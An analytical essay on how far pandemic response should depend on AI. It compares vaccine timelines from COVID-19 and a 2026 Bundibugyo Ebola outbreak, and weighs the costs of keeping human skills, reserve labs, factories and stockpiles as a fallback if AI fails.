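The first COVID-19 vaccines show how fast people could design a vaccine in 2020. The genetic sequence of the virus became public on 11 January. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence became public. The United States authorised it on 18 December, day 342. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first dose later, on day 103, but received the first authorisation, from Britain on day 326.

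The two-day design rested on years of laboratory work. Scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. They had used a lot of computing to compare sequences and reconstruct proteins from microscope images. Moderna and Pfizer also used some older machine learning, for example to clean up trial data. So these vaccines are evidence of what people could do with ordinary computers and a little AI, and a government that lost all its computers couldn't expect to match them.

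### What a month of delay costs

An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect three, people have to cut transmission by more than two thirds. The threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the average number of people each patient would normally infect. It is 33% at an *R* of 1.5 and 83% at an *R* of 6.

Several weak measures can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect three others, and three measures each remove 30% of the remaining transmission. Together they leave 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so each patient infects 1.03 others and the outbreak still grows slightly. If each measure removes 35% instead, each patient infects 0.82 others and the outbreak dies out. When each patient infects about one other person, a small improvement in contact tracing or mask use can therefore determine whether the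 outbreak grows or shrinks.

Delay is harmful because infections multiply. If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, they double six times during a 30-day delay, a 64-fold increase. With a ten-day doubling time, the increase is eightfold.

Outbreaks rarely keep doubling at a steady rate. In the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, WHO (2026) counted 534 confirmed cases in Congo and Uganda by 6 June. The total had more than tripled in eight days, although WHO attributed part of the rise to wider testing. By the end of November, the total was a little over 12,000. Cases therefore doubled every 39 days on average over that period, and at that rate a 30-day delay would have multiplied them by about 1.7. Saving a month usually helps most at the start, before people have changed their behaviour or health workers have begun tracing contacts.

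### Respirators, ventilation and far-ultraviolet light

Non-pharmaceutical measures can slow an outbreak while scientists work on a vaccine, so any delay in developing one does less harm. Of these measures, respirators have the best-understood mechanism. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but air can leak around the edges if it doesn't fit the wearer's face.

Trials show less benefit from N95 respirators than the filter's rating would suggest. In a trial published in 2019, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues randomly assigned American outpatient staff to wear N95s or ordinary medical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Staff caught influenza in 8.2% of the seasons in which they wore N95s and 7.2% of those in which they wore medical masks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But staff had to wear the N95s or masks only near patients, so they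 could have caught flu from colleagues or at home. The trial is good evidence against expecting much from part-time use, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people wore respirators nearly all the time in a severe pandemic.

Ventilation protects people without requiring them to do anything. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues studied more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region, 316 of them with mechanical ventilation, during the autumn and winter of 2021–22. They estimated that the highest ventilation rates cut students' risk of catching COVID-19 in class by about 80%. The study was not randomized, so schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways, and the true effect could be smaller.

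Far-ultraviolet light is the least proven of the three. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, it can damage airborne microbes but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that the light cut the level of an airborne bacterium by about 98%. People in a real building move around, talk at close range and go home to their families, so this doesn't mean 98% fewer infections. Evidence from occupied buildings is still scarce. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals in the air.

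Combining these measures could stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose a virus spreads through the air and each patient infects three others. If everyone has a respirator that blocks 90% of the risk but wears it for only 60% of their exposures, transmission falls by 54%, to 1.38 infections per patient. If better ventilation removes 30% of the rest, the number falls to 0.97 and the outbreak slowly shrinks. These figures are invented, and they would be too optimistic if most infections happened at home. They also don't apply to a disease like Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so responders need gloves, gowns and careful burials.

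All three need modest expertise once they are in place. Someone has to check that respirators fit. Building staff have to change filters and keep fans running, and a technician should measure the output of ultraviolet lamps and the ozone around them. Many countries already employ people with most of these skills for ordinary reasons, such as protecting construction workers from dust. A country that relied on AI for vaccines could keep these skills fairly easily, though it would still need factories or stockpiles to equip millions of people at once.

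### What people and AI did against Ebola in 2026

The Congolese outbreak offers the most detailed recent evidence of what AI adds to the response to a large emergency. The Bundibugyo virus, which caused the outbreak, is a rare relative of the Ebola virus and has no approved vaccine or treatment. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May and had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

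Detection was slow. WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records that the WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. Field teams investigated, and a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. By then the virus had probably been spreading for two months. The WHO described "a critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result (Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months, outbreak to grow* (2026)).

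These dates seem to conflict with a claim by Etien Luc Koua, who manages surveillance for the WHO in Africa. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), he says epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. The WHO platform that UKHSA's analysts search now serves 44 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region. The improvement may be real for typical outbreaks. But software that scans the news can't find an illness that nobody has reported, and this outbreak began in a conflict zone, where cases may go unreported.

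AI had a more visible role once the laboratory had confirmed the virus. WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026) reports that on 15 May, an AI-based WHO warning system put the chance of spread to Uganda at 80%. The foundation, which raises money for the WHO, presents this as a success. But a patient had died of the disease in a hospital in Kampala, Uganda's capital, on 14 May, and tested positive on the 15th. The estimate was right but came too late to warn Uganda about its first case. It could still have helped officials decide where to send staff and supplies next. The foundation says the system can't diagnose an outbreak, which laboratories still have to do.

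In *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026), CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said that AI tools were comparing the locations of cases with areas of conflict, where armed groups can put contact tracers at risk. He added that "we're kind of learning in real time". Others are collecting data that both AI and human analysts can use. Apolitical's *LOVS* describes a tool that puts scattered public reports on the outbreak into a single format, and Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* (2026) describes an analysis of how people's movements could help predict its spread.

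The clearest time saving is in writing. AI can produce a situation report in an hour instead of a day, according to Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026). For an agency that publishes a report every day, this would free roughly one full-time analyst.

Yet the response was short of people to visit patients, and a faster report does little for a team in that position. Polity's *A day in the life of Congo's overstretched Ebola surveillance teams* (2026) reports that only 27 field investigators covered Bunia, a provincial capital, in July. One of them, Kano, a veteran of the 2018–20 epidemic, complained of poor planning and inexperienced recruits, and hadn't been paid since the outbreak began. When a mother refused to let her family go to a treatment centre because she didn't believe they had Ebola, the team sent a psychologist to talk to them.

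By mid-November the virus had spread from three health zones to about 67. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, blamed insecurity above all and counted more than 80 attacks on health care in six months. It also warned that health workers were following up too few contacts (Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns of immense challenges over fragile Ebola gains* (2026)).

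The agency also reported successes. Health workers had controlled most of the outbreak's early centres, and safe burial teams handled almost 90% of registered deaths. The number of laboratories able to test for the virus had grown from two to more than two dozen. Some of the new testing sites give results within an hour, and four technicians in Mongbwalu trained to run one there (WHO Africa's *Decentralized testing speeds Ebola response*). These gains came from equipment and trained staff.

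Uganda did much better against the same virus. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes how officials quarantined contacts on the day of the first positive test and began admitting patients to an isolation unit within six hours. They had mobile high-security laboratories working in two border towns within 24 hours. The country confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them imported from Congo. It had no vaccine, but this was its ninth Ebola outbreak, and incident commander Atek Kagirita credits that experience for the fast response.

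Uganda had also contained Ebola without an approved vaccine in 2022–23, when it ended a larger outbreak of another Ebola species, with 164 cases and 77 deaths, in less than four months. That outbreak began before the release of ChatGPT, so Uganda's skill at containing Ebola predates today's AI and has lasted since its arrival. Skill doesn't fully explain the contrast with Congo, though, because most of Uganda's cases in 2026 came from abroad and Uganda wasn't fighting a war in the affected districts.

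The 2026 hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship is much less informative. Contact tracers on a ship can start from a passenger list, which they don't have in a mining town, and there seems to be no detailed public account of what AI contributed.

### How much time could AI take off a vaccine?

Scientists may need only two days to design a vaccine for a familiar kind of virus, so an AI that did it instantly would save two of CEPI's 100 days.

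The Ebola outbreak let CEPI see how fast vaccine developers could move in 2026. The University of Oxford built its candidate on the technology behind the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The candidate went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks, and the first volunteer received it on 24 July, according to Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026). People in Congo began receiving it on 30 November in an efficacy trial, which tests whether a vaccine prevents disease.

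| Milestone | CEPI's target | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First volunteer vaccinated | About day 30 | Day 65 | Day 70 |
| Large efficacy trial begins | Before day 90 | Day 198 | Day 199 |
| First authorisation | Day 100 | Day 342 | Not yet |

The target and Moderna's time are measured from the release of the viral sequence, and Oxford's from the declaration of the outbreak. Six years of progress in AI hadn't produced a visibly faster vaccine. The comparison is rough because Moderna had far more money and Oxford's trial is in a conflict zone, but it is still hard to reconcile with vaccine design being the main obstacle.

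Nicole Lurie, who leads CEPI's work on preparedness and response, explains in Think Global Health's *The Race to Develop an Ebola Bundibugyo Vaccine* (2026) that vaccine development was fast because CEPI asked developers to do animal studies and other steps in parallel. CEPI also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine by the time the efficacy trial began. A funder could make these decisions about money and risk with or without AI.

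The trial also depends on old-fashioned field work, because it enrols contacts of people with confirmed infections, much as Foege vaccinated the people around each smallpox patient. Health workers have to find those contacts first, so the shortage of field investigators could also slow the search for a vaccine.

The quickest option was an existing vaccine, Ervebo, which protects against the more common Ebola virus. Growing evidence suggests that it may also help against Bundibugyo, according to Doctors Without Borders' *MSF calls for broader access to ERVEBO vaccine during Ebola outbreak* (2026). Congo requested doses from a global stockpile in August (WHO (2026)), and Ervebo entered the efficacy trial in October, almost two months before the Oxford vaccine.

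In 2025, health workers in the Congolese province of Kasai had a suitable vaccine for an Ebola outbreak. They gave out more than 48,000 doses and ended the outbreak at 53 confirmed cases (OncoDaily's *Africa Invests in Primary Care to Weather the Next Health Shock*). The vaccine explains only part of the difference from the 2026 outbreak, which also had more time to spread before anyone identified it.

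AI could save more time when scientists don't know what to design. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half worked in 2025. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would have needed to test about 3,000 designs at the earlier rate but only five at the later one, which a small team could do in an ordinary laboratory. A protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a medicine. In a gene-therapy example, Kaelber thinks manufacturing and animal tests were probably the most expensive steps.

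Better design could also prevent some vaccines from failing. In 2020 the University of Queensland abandoned a COVID-19 vaccine because it contained a fragment of an HIV protein that made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV. The vaccine had seemed safe and had produced a good immune response. An AI that suggested a different fragment might have saved the programme, a much greater benefit than saving two days.

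AI seems less able to shorten an efficacy trial. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and had to wait until 170 had caught COVID-19 before reporting their final result. AI can help choose trial sites where the disease is spreading and check the data faster, but it can't make a side effect appear sooner. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina also expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary "for the foreseeable future".

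The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) that "faster science does not automatically mean faster defense", because institutions have to turn discoveries into vaccines that people can get. He recommends developing libraries of vaccines in advance and planning for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These trials could remove much of the wait for participants to catch the disease naturally, but they might be unethical for a disease as deadly as Ebola.

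### The case for accepting dependence

There are still good reasons to use AI. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, argues that specialised models can predict protein structures and sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. If such a tool brought a response forward by a month in an outbreak that doubled every ten days, it could prevent seven eighths of the infections that would otherwise have occurred by the end of that month. If a health agency refused this help to keep its staff in practice, people would die who could have been saved, and the failure it was guarding against might never happen.

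AI may help most with early detection. If someone had identified the Bundibugyo virus four weeks sooner, there would have been about a seventh as many infections when the response began, assuming infections doubled every ten days. Nobody has shown that AI could have done this, but even a modest chance of detecting an outbreak that much earlier would be worth paying for.

The argument is especially strong for countries with few specialists. A ministry that has never had disease modellers has no modelling skills to lose, and AI could give it competent forecasts for the first time. The WHO's African office has launched a platform with an assistant that answers officials' questions in plain language, while epidemiologists remain responsible for decisions (TechTrendsKE's *Public Health Is Becoming One of AI's Earliest Real-World Uses in Africa* (2026)). Akwagyiram argues that AI could soften the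 effect of deep cuts to Western aid.

Such platforms also need resources, however. The WHO Foundation names money, AI engineering skills and cloud storage as the main limits on expanding the WHO's system. A poor country that uses a platform to make up for a shortage of epidemiologists might therefore face a shortage of engineers instead, and find it harder to justify training either group.

Societies also depend safely on many older technologies. Vaccine programmes would collapse without refrigeration, and no laboratory keeps a team that can compare genomes by hand in case its computers fail. People accept this because the technologies are reliable, many companies supply them, and hospitals can buy backup generators. Depending on even a familiar technology can cause problems when one of these conditions isn't met. In February 2020 a faulty component in the US government's COVID-19 test kits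 delayed testing for weeks, because most other laboratories didn't yet have permission to use their own tests. AI could eventually meet these conditions, as refrigeration does, but a few companies currently control the best models.

Whether dependence is worth the risk depends on how often AI fails and how much worse people have become at responding without it. Suppose infections in a hypothetical outbreak double every 50 days until a vaccine arrives. People who never use AI need 300 days to produce a vaccine, while people with AI need 100. If the AI fails, its users need 300 days if they have kept their skills and 500 if they have come to depend on it. The table gives the average number of infections when the vaccine arrives for each infection at the start.

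| Chance that AI fails | Never use AI | Use AI and lose the skills | Use AI and keep the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 14 | 5 |
| 5% | 64 | 55 | 7 |
| 10% | 64 | 106 | 10 |

Depending on AI gives better results than avoiding it as long as AI fails in fewer than about 6% of outbreaks. Comparing average delays would make dependence look much better, because even at a 10% failure rate the dependent team takes 140 days on average, less than half as long as the team without AI. But the rare 500-day response causes more infections than the faster responses prevent. Using AI while keeping the skills gives the best result in every row, so the main objection to doing both is the cost.

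Slower spread makes dependence on AI safer. If respirators and ventilation stretched the doubling time in this example from 50 days to 100, depending on AI would be better than never using it as long as AI failed in fewer than 20% of outbreaks. A country that can't afford to keep a full team of vaccine designers could reduce the danger by buying respirators and improving its buildings' air.

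## What would keep an independent capacity alive, and at what cost?

People keep skills by using them, so the most dependable measures give staff and factories regular work to do without AI. Airlines, hospitals, power companies, the US Navy and nuclear weapons laboratories have all tried to stay ready for machine failures, with mixed results. The least demanding measures take a few days of an analyst's time, while vaccine plants cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A rough calculation suggests that up to $1 billion a year could be worth spending, but that figure depends heavily on how often AI would fail in a pandemic, which nobody knows.

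### Regular work without AI

Airlines have decades of experience with this problem. In 2013 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warned that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and that constant use of autopilots could make them slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. In its 2017 guidance, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, the FAA asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals. The captain decides when it is safe. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

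A health agency would have the same difficulty in setting a quota, because nobody knows how much practice an outbreak analyst needs. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley and Berge, 1972) gives a hint about how long a skill lasts without practice. People learned to fly a simulated spacecraft launch and then did not practice for up to several months. Their flying stayed acceptable for about two months, then became 1.7 to 3.1 times worse, depending on the measure.

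Experienced people seem to keep such skills longer. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that in Casner's study, even airline pilots who rarely practised kept their manual skills, though they lost some of their thinking skills. But *Flying the Needles* (2016), a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, reports that automation erodes fine control too. The safest reading is that newcomers need the most frequent practice and that everyone should practise the reasoning as well as the routine steps.

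Airlines often do the opposite. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines in which respondents said that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than their seniors. Some pilots avoid it because they might look bad if the airline's monitoring system flagged a small deviation. Many airlines discourage or forbid it on passenger flights. In another industry survey, cited in an ICAO document, 62% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline didn't allow unlimited manual flying, though most said it allowed some.

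The airlines have reason to be cautious, because practising manual flying with passengers on board carries a risk. The European regulator, EASA, encourages practice in its equivalent guidance, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it. Simulators are safer, but Halldale's speaker, the consultant Sunjoo Advani, considers them too forgiving to replace real flying.

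Outbreak analysts can practise manual work more safely than pilots can. An analyst could screen a day's articles by hand while the AI screened the same articles, and a colleague could compare the two lists. The practice wouldn't cause the agency to miss anything, and the agency would learn what each had overlooked. If the agency had no spare staff and relied on the analyst's work alone, and the analyst screened half as many articles without AI, working one day in ten without it would cut the total number screened by only 5%.

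Supervisors should measure analysts' skills instead of asking them whether they feel competent. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots thought they were still highly skilled, but on average they flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline licence. The airlines' experience also suggests that supervisors should keep these measurements out of staff appraisals, because otherwise analysts will find reasons not to practise.

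### Three hours of star navigation

An institution can easily restore a skill formally without restoring much ability. The US Navy stopped training its fleet to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed training for some officers in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015. An instructor told Military Times (2015) that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". The main worry was cyberattacks.

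The Navy made celestial navigation a required competency for new officers, so a future head of the Academy couldn't quietly drop it. But the Academy's course spent only three hours on it, according to the U.S. Navy. Critics at Ocean Navigator pointed out that the course left out the core of the work, such as measuring a star's height with a sextant. One person quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* thought learning to do that at sea could take a year of classes.

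Health agencies would have to decide how good a fallback needs to be. A skilled celestial navigator may be off by several miles, while satellites give a position to within yards. Celestial navigation is still accurate enough for crossing an ocean, though not for entering a harbour in fog. Similarly, a hand-drawn forecast of hospital admissions could be twice as uncertain as an AI's and still be good enough for officials to decide whether to open more wards.

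### Drills and switched-off exercises

In December 2015, hackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that operators used to control substations remotely. The companies sent crews to close the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

The Ukrainian grid crews are the best example of people taking over from a disabled control system. They knew which switches to close, and the switches still worked by hand. This was largely luck. The Ukrainian grid was less automated than many Western ones, so nobody had to pay for a special reserve of manual skill. A more automated grid or health agency would have to keep such a reserve deliberately.

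Hospitals plan for computer failure by keeping paper forms and printed medication lists, and American rules require a plan for working through an emergency that disables electronic records. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 safety reports linked to such failures. In nearly half, staff either had no procedure for working without the computers or hadn't followed the one they had. Hospitals file these reports when something goes wrong, so the failure rate across all outages is probably lower, but the study shows that a written plan may not be enough. After a cyberattack on the University of Vermont's hospital network in 2020, staff worked on paper for about a month, and some younger doctors had never done so.

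Pandemic exercises are larger, but usually test coordination. In autumn 2025 the UK ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in its history, with thousands of participants over three main days. The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island and kept the details secret so people had to react as they would to a real surprise. The government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), says officials used Pegasus to validate the Biothreats Radar, a system that combines government data with public reports. It doesn't mention a round in which officials had to manage without the Radar.

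An exercise with the AI switched off could use the same kind of secret scenario. The organisers would give several teams identical case reports, then remove the AI from half of them on the second day, without warning, so that no team gained an unfair advantage by planning for the loss on day one. They would measure how long each team took to identify the disease's main features and have outside experts score each team's advice.

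Organisers should use times and scores instead of simple pass marks, because they would reveal a decline sooner. If 8 of 10 teams passed one year and 6 of 10 the next, the difference could easily be chance. If skills fade as quickly as they did in the spacecraft study, a yearly exercise can detect the loss of a skill but won't prevent it. The FPH, the UK's professional body for public health, wants regular exercises with audits because British preparedness "repeatedly erodes between crises".

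### How nuclear designers practise

Unlike pilots, vaccine designers may get no experience with a real pandemic pathogen before they have to respond to one. Nuclear weapon designers are in a similar position, because the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since September 1992. Its laboratories have instead taken warheads apart to inspect them, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulated the rest on supercomputers.

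Two features of the US nuclear weapons programme would suit vaccine design. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each employ their own weapon designers, and the two teams review each other's work. In 2015, after years in which most staff had only maintained old designs, Congress set up a scheme to give younger designers practice in the whole process, from first concept to production.

The laboratory directors have reported every year that they don't need to resume explosive tests. That is encouraging, but nobody can directly confirm without a test that today's designers are as good as their predecessors. The programme has done better with designers than with factories. The country stopped mass-producing the plutonium cores of warheads in 1989 and has struggled to restart, and Fogbank was another production failure. The weapons budget was about $19 billion in 2024, although most of that pays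 for equipment, production and new versions of warheads. The designers also depend on supercomputers, so the programme preserves human judgment but not the ability to work without machines.

Vaccine designers can get better practice because they can test their designs. A government could pay a team to make prototype vaccines for virus families that haven't yet caused a pandemic, and to choose the targets for some of those vaccines without AI. Laboratories would then compare the team's choices with those of a team that used AI. The prototypes would be useful even if the AI never failed.

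### Training before AI, and tools that protect skill

The FAA treats manual flight as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills and wants airlines to emphasise it throughout training. Field epidemiology programmes could likewise have fellows analyse their first few outbreaks without AI. Fellows would then know what a normal analysis looks like before they had to judge an AI's.

Skills learned in early training fade, so a fellow who works unaided for six months and then uses AI for ten years may end up little better prepared than one who always used it. Working unaided also slows fellows down while they are doing real work for public health agencies. No trial has tested whether learning without AI first makes better outbreak investigators.

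Another approach is to design AI tools so that people keep thinking while they use them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August with 704 online volunteers, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Some practised without AI, and the others had an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

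After each problem, some AI users saw a short message about how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their own practice. Others earned fewer points if they asked for more help, and another group had both. The table shows the average results.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
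| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback helped, mostly by breaking a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for those who got feedback. The points made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their scores.

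However, the groups with feedback scored about the same as people who had never had AI. In the Turkish school experiment, the chatbot that only gave hints also prevented the harm but didn't improve on ordinary practice. So the best evidence is that good design can prevent a loss of learning, but not that it makes people more capable on their own.

Even the evidence for prevention is modest. The improvement from feedback was only just statistically significant, and people with the plain assistant didn't do significantly worse than those without AI, so there may have been little harm to prevent. Maier and colleagues think the plain assistant did little harm because it made people ask for complete answers. A surveillance tool could easily copy this approach by showing analysts the original article first and giving its own assessment only after they had written theirs. But the experiment was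 a single session on fractions, and nobody has tested such tools on professionals over months.

### Separate laboratories and reference materials

An agency can check an AI-designed vaccine only if it can trust its own measurements, so the laboratory that tests the vaccine shouldn't depend on the AI that designed it. In Europe, government laboratories already test batches of vaccines before they go on sale, in addition to the manufacturer's own tests. This testing gives their staff constant practice on real products, which makes it one of the more durable ways to keep an independent capacity alive.

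To extend this to AI, the laboratories would need to analyse some samples with ordinary software or by hand. Organisers of quality checks already send laboratories samples without telling them what the samples contain. They could add a few that the usual AI tool gets wrong, to see whether staff notice.

Reference materials are cheap but take time to produce. The WHO adopted its first international standard for COVID-19 antibodies in December 2020, about 11 months after the release of the viral sequence. One British laboratory makes most of the WHO's biological standards, so a second producer would be a sensible precaution.

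Testing capacity also has to grow quickly in an emergency. The UK has set up a reserve laboratory, Amplify, which the government says will be able to process 13,000 PCR tests in eight hours once it is fully running. Its ability to do that in an emergency will depend on whether staff use it between emergencies.

### The reserve plant that failed

In 2012 the US government chose three sites to develop and make vaccines in an emergency, including a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions. In 2020 the government awarded Emergent a further $628 million, mainly to reserve production space for COVID-19 vaccines. That June, a federal official warned that the company didn't have enough trained staff.

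Emergent's factory was soon making ingredients for two vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's, in the same building. In early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors found poorly trained workers, dirty conditions and too little separation between the two products. Production stopped for more than three months. The government ended the contract, and in 2022 congressional investigators reported that poor quality at the company had led to the loss of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

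The reserve plant had the equipment, but it had never made an approved vaccine on this scale, and it had to recruit and train much of its workforce during the emergency. A separate test at Johnson & Johnson's own laboratory in the Netherlands did find the contamination, and none of the spoiled doses reached patients.

A factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina, is a better model. The government helped pay for it, and its owner, CSL Seqirus, makes flu vaccine there every year. In an emergency, the company is supposed to switch to pandemic flu vaccine, with staff who already know the process. In 2024 the government ordered almost 5 million doses of bird flu vaccine from CSL Seqirus. But a plant built around flu vaccine can't easily make other products, and it depends on people continuing to buy flu vaccine.

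Britain has tried to get the same benefit from Moderna, which opened an mRNA vaccine factory near Oxford in 2025 as part of a ten-year partnership with the government. mRNA plants can switch products more easily than most plants because the process stays much the same. But the country now relies on one company for this capacity. In the United States, the government's emergency health office (ASPR, 2026) names sustaining commercial factories and stockpiled products as the "primary challenges" for its preparedness.

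None of these factories would protect against an AI failure if AI ran them. A government that pays for a reserve plant could require the owner to make at least one batch a year without AI.

### Stockpiles

Stockpiles need less skill than any other measure, and they give more time to people who have to work more slowly without AI. But supplies expire, and governments forget to replace them. The US government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

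Reusable rubber respirators would reduce this problem, because they last for years and need only new filters. Vaccine stockpiles help against known diseases such as smallpox but, unlike respirators, are unlikely to help against a new virus.

### How much is it worth paying?

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe pandemic in any year, which is close to what Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 for one as serious as COVID-19. Suppose also that AI has a 5% chance of failing in that pandemic, and that an independent capacity would then avoid $1 trillion of losses. The expected benefit each year is:

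0.02 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A government that cared only about average losses should therefore pay up to $1 billion a year. The $1 trillion figure is reasonable, given that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the answer, so the input we know least about adds the most uncertainty. The ranges below are based on judgment rather than measurement.

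| Input | Plausible range | Justified yearly spending, with the other two unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a severe pandemic | 1% to 4% | $0.5 billion to $2 billion |
| Chance that AI fails in it | 0.5% to 20% | $0.1 billion to $4 billion |
| Loss that an independent capacity would avoid | $250 billion to $3 trillion | $0.25 billion to $3 billion |

The chance that AI fails during a pandemic matters most. We can estimate roughly from history how often pandemics happen and how much harm they do, but nobody has seen a pandemic response that depended on AI. The failure rate from a normal year would also be misleading, because a pandemic could itself lead governments to restrict AI or companies to block questions about viruses.

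The estimate of avoidable loss also depends on the assumption that the reserve would work. If the reserve had only a 50% chance of working when needed, the justified spending would fall to $500 million. Emergent's record is a good reason to include the chance of failure.

The next table divides an invented budget among the measures. It shows how likely an AI failure would have to be for each measure to pay for itself, assuming that each would prevent a fifth of the $1 trillion loss.

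| Measure | Yearly cost | Chance of AI failure at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Four switched-off exercises at $5 million each | $20 million | 0.5% |
| 20 days a year without AI for 5,000 specialists, at $600 a day | $60 million | 1.5% |
| Ten independent test laboratories at $15 million each | $150 million | 3.75% |
| 500 million respirators at $1 each, replaced every five years, plus $50 million for storage | $150 million | 3.75% |
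| Two warm vaccine plants at $150 million each | $300 million | 7.5% |

The whole package costs $680 million, less than the $1 billion limit, but that doesn't make every part worthwhile. At a 5% chance of AI failure, the plants would cost more than they saved as a backup. They would still be worth buying if they also helped in pandemics where the AI worked, which they probably would. The same is true of the respirators and laboratories. Practice and exercises mainly guard against losing the AI, and they are cheap enough to justify even if that is fairly unlikely.

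The equal fifths are the weakest part of this calculation. The measures also depend on each other, since a vaccine plant is of little use without people who can test what it makes.

### What to keep first and what to let go

The skills most worth keeping are the ones that people need for checking the AI, can't relearn during an outbreak and can't replace with ordinary software.

| Task | Priority | Reason |
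|---|---|---|
| Deciding what an unusual illness report means | Keep first | It starts the response, and only regular practice teaches it |
| Choosing vaccine targets and planning which tests to run | Keep first | Few people can do it, and they need it to find flaws in an AI's design |
| Growing viruses, testing antibodies and making vaccine batches | Keep first | It depends on tacit knowledge and can take years to rebuild |
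| Tracing contacts and fitting respirators | Keep a core of trainers | New recruits can learn the basics in days |
| Modelling how an outbreak will spread | Keep simple methods | A rough forecast is often enough for a decision |
| Translating articles | Keep translation software that runs offline, and some staff who read key languages | Ordinary software does most of the work |
| Writing up situation reports and tidying code | Let go | People can do these more slowly, or do without them |
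| Comparing genomes by hand | Let go | Ordinary software has done it for decades |

Handing a task to AI is risky if newcomers learn another skill by doing it. A junior analyst who writes the daily situation report has to read the case records closely. If AI takes over the writing, a supervisor should give the analyst another reason to read them.

The capacities worth preserving would differ between countries. A country with no vaccine industry has no design skills to preserve, and would do better to protect its field investigators and regulators. Several small countries could share a vaccine design team, as long as they agreed in advance whose outbreak it would work on first.

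### Do government plans require a fallback?

The British government's July 2026 progress report lists 15 outcomes for biological security, none of which requires people to be able to work without AI. The report calls for officials to "make more use of" frontier AI models in disease surveillance and criticises past governments for being too cautious about new technology. It does warn that attackers could corrupt the biological data used to train AI or tamper with automated laboratories. The government also promises to retain the skills the strategy needs, but the report does not name them.

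The report also credits the University of Cambridge with "the first entirely AI-designed vaccine". The vaccine seems to be pEVAC-PS, whose designers relied heavily on their own knowledge of antibodies. Officials who believe that AI designed it alone may see less need to keep people who can design vaccines.

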